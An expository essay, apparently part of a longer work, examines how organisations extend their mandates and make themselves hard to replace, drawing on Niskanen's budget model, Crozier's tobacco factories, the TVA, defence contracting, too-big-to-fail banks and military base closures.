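The difference affects whether a sponsor should convert an old organisation or replace it. Suppose a new dam agency would do work worth 100 units and cost 40 to set up, for a net gain of 60. The bridge inspectorate would do the same work slightly worse, producing 90 units of value. If converting it costs 10, the gain is 80 and parliament should keep it. If most of its equipment works only on bridges and conversion costs 50, the gain is only 40. The director can still truthfully say that conversion is better than nothing, but parliament should close the inspectorate and set up the new agency.

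NATO's nuclear strategy and the large forces it kept ready near the East German border were specific to the Soviet threat, while its council, habits of consultation and joint military command were general-purpose. Wallander also identified assets specific to the problem of mistrust among members. Multinational commands and civilian control of the armed forces had reassured West Germany's neighbours when it rearmed in the 1950s.

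She predicted that NATO would shed the assets specific to the Soviet threat and build its new work on the other two kinds. NATO largely did so in the 1990s. The United States cut its troops in Europe from 325,000 to 100,000, and NATO reduced its shorter-range nuclear weapons there by 80%. Its joint command ran the peacekeeping force in Bosnia. Through the Partnership for Peace, which began in 1994, NATO trained with former enemies much as its members had long trained with one another. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999.

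Wallander sorted the assets after she knew which ones had proved useful, so the fit is weaker evidence. Most of her interviews were with American officials who had worked on the changes and had reason to think well of them. The Warsaw Pact, NATO's Soviet-led rival, also had a joint command but dissolved in 1991 because its members wanted to leave. Reusable assets therefore seem to help only if the sponsors want the organisation to continue. Wallander accepted that American commitment was essential, and officials told her that until about 1993 NATO had lasted mainly through inertia and a general feeling that it must not disappear.

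Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 returned NATO to its original mission. Members had to rebuild some of the heavy forces they had given up, but they did not have to create a new alliance. Keeping an organisation whose mission has ended can therefore work as insurance in case the mission returns. Some critics reply that NATO's eastward expansion, part of its new mission, helped to bring the threat back.

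### Growth by redefining the problem

An organisation can also grow without completing its existing mission, if its officials persuade the sponsor that a problem is larger than it looked or belongs to a different category. Harry Anslinger ran the US Federal Bureau of Narcotics from its creation in 1930 until 1962. The Bureau enforced federal controls on opiates and cocaine, and at first it treated marijuana as a matter for the states. In a report published in 1932, it complained that newspaper stories exaggerated the marijuana problem. By the summer of 1937 Anslinger was calling marijuana the "Assassin of Youth" in a national magazine, and that August President Roosevelt signed a law that taxed and restricted the drug nationwide.

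Dickson (1968), in *Bureaucracy and morality*, argued that the Federal Bureau of Narcotics pushed for the Marihuana Tax Act to look more necessary because its budget was shrinking. He was replying to the view that Anslinger, the Bureau's head, was on a moral crusade. Dickson reasoned that a moralist would have tried to convince the public first, whereas a bureaucrat would get the law passed and then build support for his new powers. Most of the Bureau's publicity did come after the law. Bonnie and Whitebread, in *Passage of the Marihuana Tax Act of 1937*, went further and concluded that the Bureau had "hoodwinked" Congress.

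The historian David Musto disputed the bureaucratic explanation in *The History of the Marihuana Tax Act of 1937* (1972). He argued that the pressure for a federal law came from police, prosecutors and citizens' groups in the Southwest and West, who associated marijuana with Mexican immigrants. Hostility to the immigrants grew when the Depression made jobs scarce. The Bureau did not want the extra work and urged the states to pass their own laws, which Anslinger was still recommending in January 1937. Musto thinks the Treasury, which controlled the Bureau, decided to give way, probably in 1935. The National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse's *History of Marihuana Legislation* also dates the growth in national concern to after 1935, and records that the Treasury sent the bill to Congress in April 1937 on the commissioner's behalf.

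Part of Musto's evidence is what Anslinger told him in 1970, when Anslinger had good reason to want others to share the blame for an increasingly unpopular law. The Bureau's early reports are stronger evidence, because nobody writing in 1932 could have been trying to win a later argument. They are hard to reconcile with the claim that the Bureau sought this power from the start. Dickson's point about timing is also weaker than it looks, since officials told to enforce a law they did not want may publicise the danger afterwards to justify the work.

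Even if Musto is right about where the law came from, the Bureau may still have misled Congress. It could have resisted taking on marijuana until its superiors decided, and then exaggerated the danger to get their bill passed. Its early reluctance may also have been self-protective, because its powers over opiates rested on a tax law, the Harrison Act, and a court case over a similar marijuana law could have put those powers at risk.

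International organisations often have more freedom to define problems than a bureau under a finance ministry. In *Rules for the World* (2004), the political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argued that governments defer to these organisations partly for their expertise and partly because they appear to apply impersonal rules and serve principles that others accept. This deference lets the organisations' staff decide what counts as a case of a problem, who is responsible for it and what would solve it.

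The IMF began by lending to countries that could not pay for their imports. Its economists traced the problem to government spending and credit, so the remedy was to change domestic policy. When programmes failed, they looked for deeper causes, such as the tax system or state-owned firms, and attached conditions to those too. Each step followed from the one before, and the IMF's mandate widened as its programmes failed. The UN's refugee agency started work in 1951 with a three-year term, mainly to help Europeans displaced by the Second World War. It later helped people displaced elsewhere, including many who had never left their own countries.

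Barnett and Finnemore did not think self-interest explained most of this. The economists believed their analysis, and governments often asked the refugee agency to do more. Their account fits people who sincerely identify a mission with their organisation better than it fits people seeking jobs. That sincerity also makes expansion harder for sponsors to judge, because they rely on the organisation's own experts to say whether the wider definition is right.

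### Agencies that refuse new work

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the American political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that agencies often value autonomy more than size. Officials like having a clear task that no rival shares and that most people support. They tend to avoid work that differs from their central job, requires cooperation with other agencies or makes enemies. J. Edgar Hoover, who directed the FBI until 1972, kept it out of drug enforcement for decades, partly because he feared that traffickers would corrupt his agents. This left that work to Anslinger's bureau. Wilson relied on case studies, so he showed that such refusals happen and make sense, but not how common they are.

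NATO's military staffs behaved as Wilson would expect. Wallander reports that in 1992 and 1993 officers and politicians in member countries were deeply reluctant to give up planning for collective defence and take on peacekeeping in Bosnia. The pressure to do so came from the war and the UN's failure to stop it. Officers also hesitated to share their procedures with countries from which they had kept them secret for forty years. Once the joint exercises began, the officers became enthusiastic supporters.

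The Bureau of Narcotics changed similarly, giving marijuana more space in its annual reports after 1935. An organisation that accepts a task unwillingly may therefore defend it strongly a few years later, once it has trained people and built a reputation around the work. A historian who looks only at the later defence could easily conclude that the organisation wanted the task from the start.

### Telling useful adaptation from self-serving expansion

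A sponsor can learn most by asking whether anyone compared the new mission with closing the organisation and giving the money to another one. The March of Dimes handled this comparison poorly. O'Connor and his colleagues asked whether the foundation had to close, but their surveys measured support for it, and O'Connor said that closing it would be "a criminal disservice to the American people". Baghdady and Maddock describe no estimate of what existing charities could have done with the same donations.

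An organisation's reasons for choosing a new problem also matter. It can reasonably choose one that suits its existing assets, because that makes conversion easier. The choice is more worrying if the problem suits the organisation's fundraising rather than its ability to solve the problem. The foundation's choice of birth defects was mixed on this count. Its research experience and its work with disabled children were relevant, but it passed over old age partly because that cause would not have appealed to chapters and volunteers.

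The charity did much better on openness. O'Connor announced the change at a press conference covered nationwide on radio and television. Donors could reject the new mission by keeping their money, and many did for ten years. This is a stronger check than parliament has over the bridge inspectorate, because each donor could leave without anyone else's agreement. The later recovery suggests that enough people wanted the new work, although it does not show that birth defects were the best use of their money.

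Willingness to give up work is another useful sign. In 1958 the smaller Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation asked O'Connor to delay entering its field for a year. He refused, saying that diseases did not belong to particular organisations. Six years later he handed the arthritis programme to a strengthened version of that charity, with one of his own senior doctors as its president. An organisation interested only in its own size would probably have kept the programme, though by then O'Connor's organisation also had a financial reason to concentrate on fewer things.

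Finally, a sponsor can ask what would count as finishing the new job. The campaign against polio could be finished, which is why the foundation had to consider closing. It then took on birth defects, a large group of conditions with many causes, and has since added premature birth and infant mortality. March of Dimes' *Our mission* now describes its work in terms of the health of mothers and babies. Nobody is likely to announce that this work is complete, so donors may never get another occasion like April 1955 to decide whether the charity should continue.

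## Whether officials try to maximise their budgets

Explanations of why mandates grow often assume that officials want the largest budgets they can get. This can't be true of all officials, since some agencies turn work away, but the assumption is precise enough for us to work out its consequences. William Niskanen, an American economist who was then a defence analyst, did this in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968). He argued that salary, perks, reputation, power and patronage all increase with a bureau's budget. He also argued that more money makes a bureau easier to run and to change, so even a public-spirited official would want a bigger budget.

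### The model

Suppose the director of the bridge inspectorate offers parliament *Q* surveys a year in return for a lump sum. In the notation of Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, the most that parliament would pay for them is

*B* = *aQ* − *bQ*²

and the lowest possible cost of doing them is

*C* = *cQ* + *dQ*²

Inspectors start with the riskiest bridges, so each extra survey is worth less than the one before. Each also costs more than the last. Only the director knows *C*.

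The efficient number of surveys is the one at which an extra survey is worth exactly what it costs. Its value is *a* − 2*bQ* and its cost is *c* + 2*dQ*, and these are equal when

*Q* = (*a* − *c*) / (2(*b* + *d*))

The director, however, wants the largest budget that still covers her costs. She adds surveys until *aQ* − *bQ*² = *cQ* + *dQ*², which gives

*Q* = (*a* − *c*) / (*b* + *d*)

This is twice the efficient number. If costs are low, she may first reach *Q* = *a*/(2*b*) and stop there, because parliament would pay nothing for another survey.

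Let *a* = 100, *b* = 1, *c* = 20 and *d* = 1, with money in thousands of pounds. The efficient number is 20 surveys, which are worth £1.6 million and cost £800,000, leaving a surplus of £800,000. The director chooses 40, which are worth £2.4 million and cost £2.4 million, so there is no surplus. The last survey costs about £100,000 and is worth about £20,000. The inspectors do every survey as cheaply as possible, so an auditor would find nothing wrong, even though they do twice the efficient number.

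Now suppose better equipment reduces *d* to 0.25. The budget could cover 64 surveys, but parliament has no use for more than 50. It pays £2.5 million for work that costs £1.625 million, so the director has £875,000 to spare. Niskanen called such money "fat" and warned analysts not to expect officials to help them find it.

The model also gives the director a reason to campaign. In the original example, if she persuades parliament that every survey is worth £10,000 more, the efficient number rises from 20 to 22.5, but hers rises from 40 to 45. Niskanen expected officials to spend much time on such promotion, with support from the bureau's suppliers. *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* (Conybeare, 1984) points out that without some change of this kind, the model explains why a budget is too large but not why it keeps growing.

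### Secrecy and the ultimatum

Parliament would much rather order 20 surveys for £800,000. The economist David Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* describes how a director could prevent this by exaggerating the cost of every smaller programme. If she says that 20 surveys would cost £1.7 million, parliament won't want them, because they are worth only £1.6 million. Once she has made similar claims about every number below 40, parliament will accept 40 surveys for slightly less than £2.4 million.

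Her inflated mandate therefore depends on keeping adverse evidence, the true cost of 20 surveys, from parliament.

She must also be able to make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Conybeare shows that a bureau that can't extract the full value of its work from its sponsor may even produce less than a private industry would. In practice, sponsors are seldom so passive. According to Cornejo Rallo's *Controlando al "burócrata maximizador del presupuesto"* (2021), Chile's budget law limits both how many people an agency may employ and how much it may spend on them.

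Miller and Moe let parliament bargain by paying a flat price per survey. If parliament first reveals how many surveys it would buy at each price, the director chooses the price that brings in the most money, £50,000, and parliament buys 25 surveys.

Suppose parliament instead hides its demand and asks the director how many surveys she would do at each price. She wants the largest budget she can get at any price, so she offers as many surveys as the money will cover. Her answers reveal her true average cost, so parliament can order the efficient 20 and pay only what they cost. Miller and Moe admit that these conditions are unrealistic. A director who has dealt with the same committee for years can probably guess what it would pay.

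The ultimatum is also weaker if parliament would still get something after refusing it. Suppose that when parliament says no, last year's programme continues, with 10 surveys at a cost of £300,000. Those surveys are worth £900,000, which leaves parliament with a net gain of £600,000, so it is better off refusing any offer that would leave it with less. The most the director can now get is £1.5 million for 30 surveys.

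Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal studied this effect in school districts in Oregon and New York, where voters had to approve the budget. According to Niskanen's *A Reassessment* (1996), they found that spending per pupil was about 15% higher in districts where the fallback budget was too small to keep the schools open than in districts where it was sufficient. Niskanen thought this was probably the best evidence for his general approach. The results are good evidence that whoever writes the proposal can exploit a bad alternative, but they don't establish why that person or group wants the money. School boards might have asked for more because they believed the pupils needed it.

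### Slack instead of surveys

In 1974 Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger pointed out that, in this model, the director who does 40 surveys spends her whole budget on them and has nothing left for a nicer office or an easier day. They suggested that officials instead maximise what economists call *slack*, the difference between the budget and the lowest cost of doing the work.

In the example, slack is *B* − *C* = 80*Q* − 2*Q*², which is greatest at 20 surveys. Parliament now gets the efficient number of surveys instead of too many, but it pays £1.6 million for work that costs £800,000. If the director values both output and slack, she will choose a number between 20 and 40.

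Civil service rules prevent officials from pocketing the slack in their budgets, so they take it in other forms, such as not having to keep all their staff fully occupied. Weimer (2013) explains in *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* that officials also have a reason to hide the slack, because a sponsor who discovered the true cost would cut the next budget. In this version of the theory, secrecy therefore matters at least as much as budget size.

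A director's desire for slack also undermines Miller and Moe's remedy. A director who wants slack behaves like a profit-seeking contractor and offers fewer surveys at each price. Parliament ends up with about 13 surveys and gains less than it would if she wanted only a big budget.

| Arrangement (money in £ thousands) | Surveys | Budget | Lowest cost | Parliament's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum, director wants budget | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
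| Ultimatum, director wants slack | 20 | 1,600 | 800 | 0 |
| Ultimatum, with last year's programme as fallback | 30 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 600 |
| Parliament reveals its demand, director wants budget | 25 | 1,250 | 1,125 | 625 |
| Parliament hides its demand, director wants budget | 20 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Parliament hides its demand, director wants slack | 13.3 | 622 | 444 | 533 |

### Small offices near the minister

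According to Dollery and Hamburger (1995), in *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy*, the British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy set out to refute economic theories of bureaucracy but ended up producing one. He dropped the assumption that one person decides what a bureau does. Winning a larger budget takes effort from senior officials, but much of the benefit goes to their juniors through extra posts and promotions. Senior officials can often improve their own working lives more easily in other ways.

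Officials' incentives also depend on the type of budget. Dunleavy separated the *core budget*, which a bureau spends on its own operations, from the *programme budget*, which includes money it passes on to others. A pensions office might pay out £10 billion a year and spend £100 million on running itself. If its director wins another £1 billion for pensioners, she has to argue with the finance ministry to get it and gains hardly any staff. Dunleavy expected officials to seek bigger budgets mainly where the core budget is most of the total, as in an inspectorate or a tax office.

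Elsewhere, he thought, senior officials would prefer *bureau-shaping*. They want interesting policy work close to political power, without a large workforce to manage, so they hand routine services to separate agencies or contractors. Such an official might welcome a budget cut that the director in Niskanen's model would fight.

### What the tests found

Johnson and Libecap (1994), in *The Implications of a Protected Bureaucracy*, found that pay barely rose with agency growth in the American federal government, which is evidence against the idea that officials seek growth to raise their pay. An agency had to more than double in size for its senior administrative and professional staff to earn 3.3% more than those in an agency that had not grown. Staff in the smallest agencies earned about 1% more than those in the largest. Congress sets pay nationally and caps it for senior career officials,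 so directors can do little to raise their own salaries by expanding their agencies. Power and prestige may still increase with size, but the pay figures don't measure those.

An agency may also be easier to close when its staff have secure jobs. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, at the start of 1985. Its staff had fallen from 734 in 1980 to 367 in 1984 without compulsory redundancies, and most of those who remained moved to the Department of Transportation. Johnson and Libecap found no sustained resistance from career officials. This is consistent with officials mainly fearing for their jobs. However, many offices moved almost unchanged, so the staff had little to resist.

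Other officials have put their convictions ahead of their budgets. For years, selling more timber suited both the US Forest Service's finances and the foresters who ran it. But the service later recruited many more wildlife biologists. The number in its parent department rose from 121 in 1972 to 1,159 in 1991. By then, according to Johnson and Libecap, some top officials would rather sacrifice their budgets, and even their jobs, than expand the timber harvest.

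In 1996 and 1997 the political scientist Julie Dolan surveyed members of the Senior Executive Service, the highest-ranking career officials in the American government, about their spending preferences. Government Executive (2002) reports that they favoured less spending than the public did on 13 of 15 programmes, all except the environment and foreign aid. For example, 47% of the public wanted to spend more on Social Security, but fewer than 10% of the executives did.

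Wanting less spending than the public is a fairly easy test for officials to pass, because people answering a survey can ask for more of everything without paying for it. Dolan accepted this and added that executives know more about what the government already spends. Her stronger evidence is that they did not favour their own departments. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted less spending than the public on health care, child care and AIDS research, and thought extra money would be better spent on state schools. Officials might still ask for more in a budget negotiation than in a survey.

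Niskanen's model can also be tested without questioning officials. Under the model, total spending on a public service should never rise because the service has become more expensive to provide. In the example, if *c* rises from 20 to 30, the inspectorate does 35 surveys instead of 40 and its budget falls from £2.4 million to £2.275 million. Thomas McGuire's *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981) found that existing research did not support this prediction. Conybeare notes that spending fell as costs rose in only 6 of the 19 estimates McGuire collected. Most of the estimates came from local government, where McGuire thought sponsors knew more and had more control. Niskanen later read some of this research more favourably, but he agreed that the evidence was contradictory.

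Dollery and Hamburger tested Niskanen's and Dunleavy's models on Australian federal bureaus between 1982–83 and 1991–92. Niskanen's model implies that most bureaus should have grown. Among those that lasted the whole period, excluding the ten largest and ten smallest, average staff rose by 17%, from 317 to 371. But total staff across all bureaus fell from about 248,000 to 230,000, so if every director was trying to expand their bureau, many failed.

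Dunleavy's model did no better. Of 67 new bureaus, only 15 clearly came from separating policy work from service delivery. Bureaus with a large core budget did not grow faster than others. Dollery and Hamburger thought the government's priorities explained more. Labor was in office throughout, and staffing rose by 35% in social services while it fell by 19% in defence, intelligence and foreign affairs. Dollery and Hamburger did not adjust for changes in population, technology or economic growth, but those changes seem unlikely to produce a pattern that matched the governing party's preferences so well.

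Officials' aims also seem to vary too much for a single motive to explain them. In *The Policy Preferences of Senior Civil Servants*, Naseer, Mehmood and colleagues (2025) had nearly 1,000 senior Pakistani officials divide money between their two main policy priorities. Most chose consistently, but they differed widely in how readily they would give up one priority for the other. The experiment did not test whether they wanted larger budgets overall.

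### What survives of the model

Niskanen later abandoned his assumption that officials maximise their budgets. In a 1975 article he assumed that they value both output and slack, and by 1996 he thought the original assumption should be replaced by one that they maximise slack. He suspected that his years in defence had misled him, because military officers can win promotion only within their own service and so have an unusually strong interest in its growth. He still allowed that some zealots will sacrifice slack to raise a bureau's output, but he thought they usually lose.

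He also accepted that legislative committees bargain hard, though not necessarily on the public's behalf. A committee can threaten closer scrutiny and settle for a share of the slack, for instance by having the bureau place jobs and contracts in its members' districts. Neither side then has much reason to eliminate the waste. This seriously complicates the sponsor's problem as described so far, because some sponsors may not want the adverse evidence either. Niskanen admitted that he did not know how to test how much of the waste was due to politicians and how much to officials.

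Niskanen's claims about bargaining power have held up better than his claims about motive. An official who alone knows the costs, and whose sponsor has no good alternative, can get more money than the work requires, whether she wants it for surveys, comfort or a cause she believes in. Research on efficiency is consistent with this. One review found that public producers were mostly less efficient than private ones, but another researcher re-examined the same studies and found that the difference depended on competition rather than ownership. In 1968 Niskanen had proposed that bureaus should be free to compete for one another's work. For the bridge inspectorate, that would mean keeping a second body able to do the surveys, so that parliament could check the director's figures and turn to the other body if it refused her offer.

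## How organisations become indispensable and make leaving costly

Parliament can threaten to send its bridge surveys elsewhere only as long as someone else can do them. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the American sociologist Richard Emerson stated the general principle that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants something A can provide, and falls as B finds it easier to get elsewhere. The cost of the alternative also matters, so a second surveying firm that charges ten times as much barely reduces parliament's dependence.

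Power in this sense belongs to a relationship, not an organisation. The inspectorate may be able to dictate to a small council with no engineers but have little power over a railway company that employs its own. Emerson also defined power as a potential, which may exist unused. A sponsor that has never quarrelled with an agency may therefore not know how dependent on the agency it has become.

Emerson described four ways the weaker party can restore the balance. Parliament could decide it needs fewer surveys, or train other surveyors. It could give the director something she values, such as public honours. Or the councils that pay her could bargain as a group, so that she can't play one off against another. Emerson distinguished these from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its own values until the demands hurt less. A parliament that comes to see late reports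 as normal will mind them less while remaining just as dependent.

### The maintenance workers in the tobacco factories

In the 1950s, the French sociologist Michel Crozier studied the factories of France's state tobacco monopoly, which he disguised as the "Industrial Monopoly". *Les ateliers du Monopole Industriel*, a French teaching case that draws on his research, describes workplaces where rules covered almost everything. Staff had complete job security, and seniority decided who worked at which machine. Each workshop had 60 to 120 production workers, mostly women, and about a dozen maintenance workers. A maintenance worker typically had sole charge of three machines.

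When a machine stopped for less than an hour and a half, its operators had to work harder afterwards to make up the lost output. If the stoppage lasted longer, they could be sent to duller, worse-paid work. Their supervisor could do nothing about a slow repair because the maintenance workers answered to a different manager.

*Actors and Systems* (Crozier and Friedberg, 1980) explains that the maintenance workers protected this position by hiding the machine plans and maintenance bulletins, so nobody else could learn to repair the machines or work out how long a repair should take.

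Crozier's *O Fenômeno Burocrático*, the Portuguese edition of his 1964 book, reports that only a third of production workers said maintenance staff did what they could to repair machines quickly, yet 84% said they got on well with their own maintenance worker. In two of the factories, 45% of machine operators thought the maintenance workers did their best, compared with 25% of the other production workers, who never dealt with them directly. Crozier interprets this as resentment, which people find hardest to express when they are most dependent. Those percentages come from only 58 people, and the operators may have known the maintenance workers better. But the operators also complained more than the others about the technical service as a whole, which fits Crozier's reading.

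When production workers were asked whose job mattered most to running the factory, 2% named the maintenance workers. Crozier considered the maintenance workers' power hidden and illegitimate, so he would not have expected people to acknowledge it in a survey. That is plausible, but it means his conclusion that they held power rests heavily on how he interpreted the interviews.

The monopoly's machines stopped often because the raw material varied. Other factories in France and abroad had similar trouble but handled it much better. Stoppages were the only important event that the monopoly's managers could neither predict nor regulate. *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of Crozier's book, argues that controlling a source of uncertainty gives people more power the fewer other sources remain. A parliament that fixes an agency's pay, staffing and procedures in detail may therefore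 give great power to whoever handles the one thing it can't write rules for.

In 1971 David Hickson and four colleagues developed Crozier's idea into a "strategic contingencies" theory. A department gains power when it is hard to replace and copes with an uncertainty that matters to the rest of the organisation. Coping is essential because a mechanic who couldn't mend the machines would have had no power over anyone. Hickson recalls in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* that the team tested the theory in small breweries and packaging factories because they all had the same departments, and that the results were clear. Later support was weaker. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, studied 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version.

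An earlier study by the sociologist Charles Perrow fits the theory poorly. He asked staff at 12 manufacturing firms which department had the most power, and sales came first in ten. According to *Power within organizations* (2012), research and development almost always came last, even though Perrow had expected it to do better in firms whose products involved many unsolved problems. He suggested that a powerful department can steer the firm towards uncertainties it controls, perhaps for ten or fifteen years. This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any powerful department will then seem to handle something crucial.

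### When leaving stops paying

A *switching cost* is the expense, disruption or risk that a sponsor or user must accept to replace an organisation. Leaving makes sense only if the gain from the replacement outweighs it.

Suppose a rival would do the inspectorate's work better, and the improvement is worth 30 in total. Switching costs 20 in the first year, and the cost rises by 5 each year. Parliament would gain 10 by switching in year one and 5 in year two, and would break even in year three. From year four it would lose by switching, even though the rival's advantage is still worth 30. By year seven switching costs 50, so the value of the inspectorate's work could fall by another 20 before switching was worthwhile again.

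Parliament could have foreseen this and left in the first year, but the costs of switching come at once, while the gains may take years. If the gain of 30 comes as 3 a year for ten years, a minister who expects to stay in office for four years sees a gain of 12 against a cost of 20, so she leaves the decision to her successor, who faces a higher cost.

If parliament wants to replace the bridge inspectorate, it faces the switching cost of copying forty years of records into another organisation's computers. That cost rises every year if the inspectors keep the records in a format only they can read. Money already spent on the inspectorate is not a switching cost, because it is gone whether parliament leaves or stays. Long contracts add penalties for leaving early. Specialised staff make the inspectorate slower to replace, particularly if it is the only place that trains them. If it opens an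 office in every region, closing it will eliminate jobs in every region.

All four can have innocent explanations. An organisation with a long contract may buy expensive equipment that it would otherwise not risk buying, and regional offices put inspectors near bridges. Whatever the reason, the sponsor finds it harder to leave, as does a firm that has built its work around one AI system.

The Post Office found it hard to leave Horizon. In the mid-2010s it abandoned an attempt to move to an IBM system and extended its contract with Fujitsu. In 2025, more than five years after the High Court found serious faults in earlier versions of Horizon, post offices still used it and the Post Office still paid Fujitsu to help run it.

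### The Tennessee Valley Authority's allies

An organisation can also make itself harder to close by giving other people a stake in it. One way is to bring outsiders who might threaten it into its decision-making, which Philip Selznick called *co-optation* in his 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA).

He distinguished two forms. In formal co-optation, people get seats and duties but little power. The TVA's county farmers' associations were mostly of this kind, helping run a programme that others had designed. In informal co-optation, the organisation gives real influence to people whose opposition could threaten it, often without admitting it. The TVA did this with the region's agricultural colleges. It made fertiliser and relied on the colleges' local advisers to get farmers to try it. Those advisers had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a powerful lobby of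 mainly better-off farmers.

The colleges gained money, staff and a reason to defend the TVA in Washington. They also gained allies among the TVA's agricultural staff, who opposed federal agencies that worked with poor tenant farmers. The same staff helped overturn an early policy of buying wide strips of land around the reservoirs for public use.

The TVA's local support lasted. President Obama's budget in 2013 raised the possibility of selling the TVA, and President Trump's in 2018 proposed selling its power lines. Lamar Alexander, a Republican senator from Tennessee, opposed both ideas, and neither sale happened.

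By then the support probably had more to do with electricity than with farm colleges, and it may have been deserved. Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti estimated in 2014 that the TVA's direct investments had raised national manufacturing productivity by more than the programme cost. They also found that the gains from industry clustering in the region were offset by losses elsewhere in the country. People in Tennessee could therefore value the TVA for benefits that, from Congress's point of view, were partly a transfer from other states.

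### Defence contracts in many districts

A defence contractor can create local supporters by choosing where to buy parts. Lockheed Martin advertised that its F-22 fighter supported 95,000 jobs, with suppliers in 44 states. In 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, wanted to stop production at 187 aircraft. Many senators with F-22 work in their states fought to continue it, but President Obama threatened a veto and the Senate voted 58 to 40 to end it.

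Spreading contracts across many states doesn't guarantee a weapon's survival. Richard Fleisher found in 1985 that senators' ideology predicted their votes on the B-1 bomber better than the contracts their states received. It is also hard to tell whether contracts create support for a weapon, because contractors may place work where legislators already support them. Local jobs may still matter in a close vote, when a contractor needs to win over only a few members who have no strong opinion about the weapon.

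Congress sometimes eliminates the alternatives to a supplier. For several years it paid for two competing engines for the F-35 fighter, one from Pratt & Whitney and one from General Electric and Rolls-Royce. In 2011 the House voted 233 to 198 to stop funding the second engine. The decision saved money immediately but left the Pentagon with a single supplier for an engine it would need for decades.

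Keeping a second supplier is a form of insurance that can cost too much. In the earlier example, suppose parliament pays a rival 3 a year from year two to stay ready, which holds the switching cost at 20. By year seven it has spent 18 and can gain 10 by leaving, so it is 8 worse off than if it had kept the inspectorate without paying a rival and the work had stayed the same. The insurance is worth buying only if, without a rival, the inspectorate would have let its work deteriorate by more than 8.

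### Banks that governments can't let fail

The collapse of a large bank can be costly even for people who have never used it, because it may bring down other banks and stop payments. If lenders expect the government to rescue the bank, they will accept a lower rate of interest. On £500 billion of borrowing, a rate 0.3 percentage points lower saves the bank £1.5 billion a year. Economists call this saving an implicit subsidy, because the government has not promised a rescue and pays nothing until there is a crisis.

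In 2014 the International Monetary Fund estimated that the subsidy to the most important banks in 2011 and 2012 was worth up to $70 billion a year in the United States and up to $300 billion in the euro area, though both estimates had wide ranges. Large banks may also borrow cheaply for other reasons, for instance because investors can easily resell their bonds. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, reported the same year that large American banks had cheaper funding during the financial crisis, but that most of its models showed the advantage shrinking or reversing by 2013. It found that the advantage would probably return if credit risk rose to crisis levels.

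Some banks seem to have been willing to pay for this status. In 2013, Elijah Brewer and Julapa Jagtiani estimated that buyers had paid at least $15 billion extra in eight American mergers that took them past $100 billion in assets, a size at which investors might expect a rescue. The buyers may have overestimated other benefits of size, so the premium doesn't prove they were after a government guarantee.

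### Why captive users may stop complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation in decline. People can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Closing off exit may increase voice, because people who would have left remain. But it can also make complaining seem pointless, because complaints carry more weight when the people making them could leave.

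Suppose a council loses 0.8 in time and goodwill by complaining to its inspectorate about late surveys. If it can change supplier next year, a successful complaint is worth only 2 to it, but the complaint has a 50% chance of working because the inspectors take the threat of leaving seriously. The expected benefit is 1, so the council complains. If the council is tied to the inspectorate for good, a successful complaint is worth 10, because the council will use the service for many years. If the chance of success falls to 20%, the expected benefit is 2 and the council has more reason to complain than before. If it falls to 5%, the expected benefit is 0.5 and the council keeps quiet.

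Captive users should therefore complain more if the organisation still needs something from them. Joshua Gans, Avi Goldfarb and Mara Lederman tested a similar idea in 2021 using tweets to US airlines. Customers tweeted at an airline more when its flights ran late, and the effect was stronger where it operated a large share of the flights. Airlines were also more likely to reply to customers from those places, presumably because they would fly with the airline again.

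The tobacco workers were in a much weaker position. They could move to another job in the workshop, usually for slightly less pay, but they couldn't choose who mended their machine. Three-quarters of them belonged to a union, but maintenance workers held the responsible posts in it, so anyone with a complaint about slow repairs would have had to take it to the repairers' colleagues.

Making it easy to leave can also keep an organisation from improving. Nigeria's railways puzzled Hirschman because they stayed bad even though lorries were taking their customers. He concluded that the customers most likely to complain had been the first to switch to lorries, while the railway's managers could count on the state to cover its losses. The managers of a badly run monopoly may therefore welcome a small competitor that takes away their most demanding customers. Giving users an alternative is likely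 to help only if the people in charge suffer when users leave.

### Making it easier to leave

American military bases were hard to close because each one had a member of Congress to defend it. A 1977 law made closures slower and easier to obstruct, and the Pentagon closed no major base for the next decade. Congress began using independent commissions in 1988. A commission reviewed the Pentagon's proposals and produced one list, which the president could accept or send back. Congress could then reject the whole list but could not amend it.

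The single list changes how members vote. Suppose there are 100 districts and ten unnecessary bases. Closing a base saves each district 0.5, but costs the base's own district 20. If members vote on one base at a time and agree to protect each other's, all ten stay open. With a single list, the 90 districts without a base on it gain 5 each and the other ten lose 15 each, so the list passes easily. The House voted 324 to 85 against rejecting the 2005 list.

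Five rounds between 1988 and 2005 closed more than 100 major bases, and the Pentagon puts the total savings at about $12 billion a year. The last round was the least impressive. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that its one-off costs had risen from $21 billion to about $35 billion, and that the expected net savings over 20 years had fallen by 72%, to $9.9 billion. Much of that round moved and reorganised units instead of closing bases. The Pentagon later asked Congress several times for another round, and Congress refused. This reflects the remedy's main weakness, which is that it works only when legislators agree in advance to give up their usual power to intervene.

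Bank resolution plans, or "living wills", are meant to limit the damage from letting a bank fail. Since the financial crisis, large banks in the United States have had to show regulators how they could go bankrupt without a public rescue. In 2016 regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight largest, which then had to revise them. Switzerland required similar plans, but when Credit Suisse was about to collapse in March 2023, the government instead arranged for the rival bank UBS to buy it, with large public guarantees. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said that following the plan would probably have set off an international crisis. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, later concluded that the plan could have worked. Switzerland now has one giant bank instead of two, so its government is probably more dependent on UBS than before.

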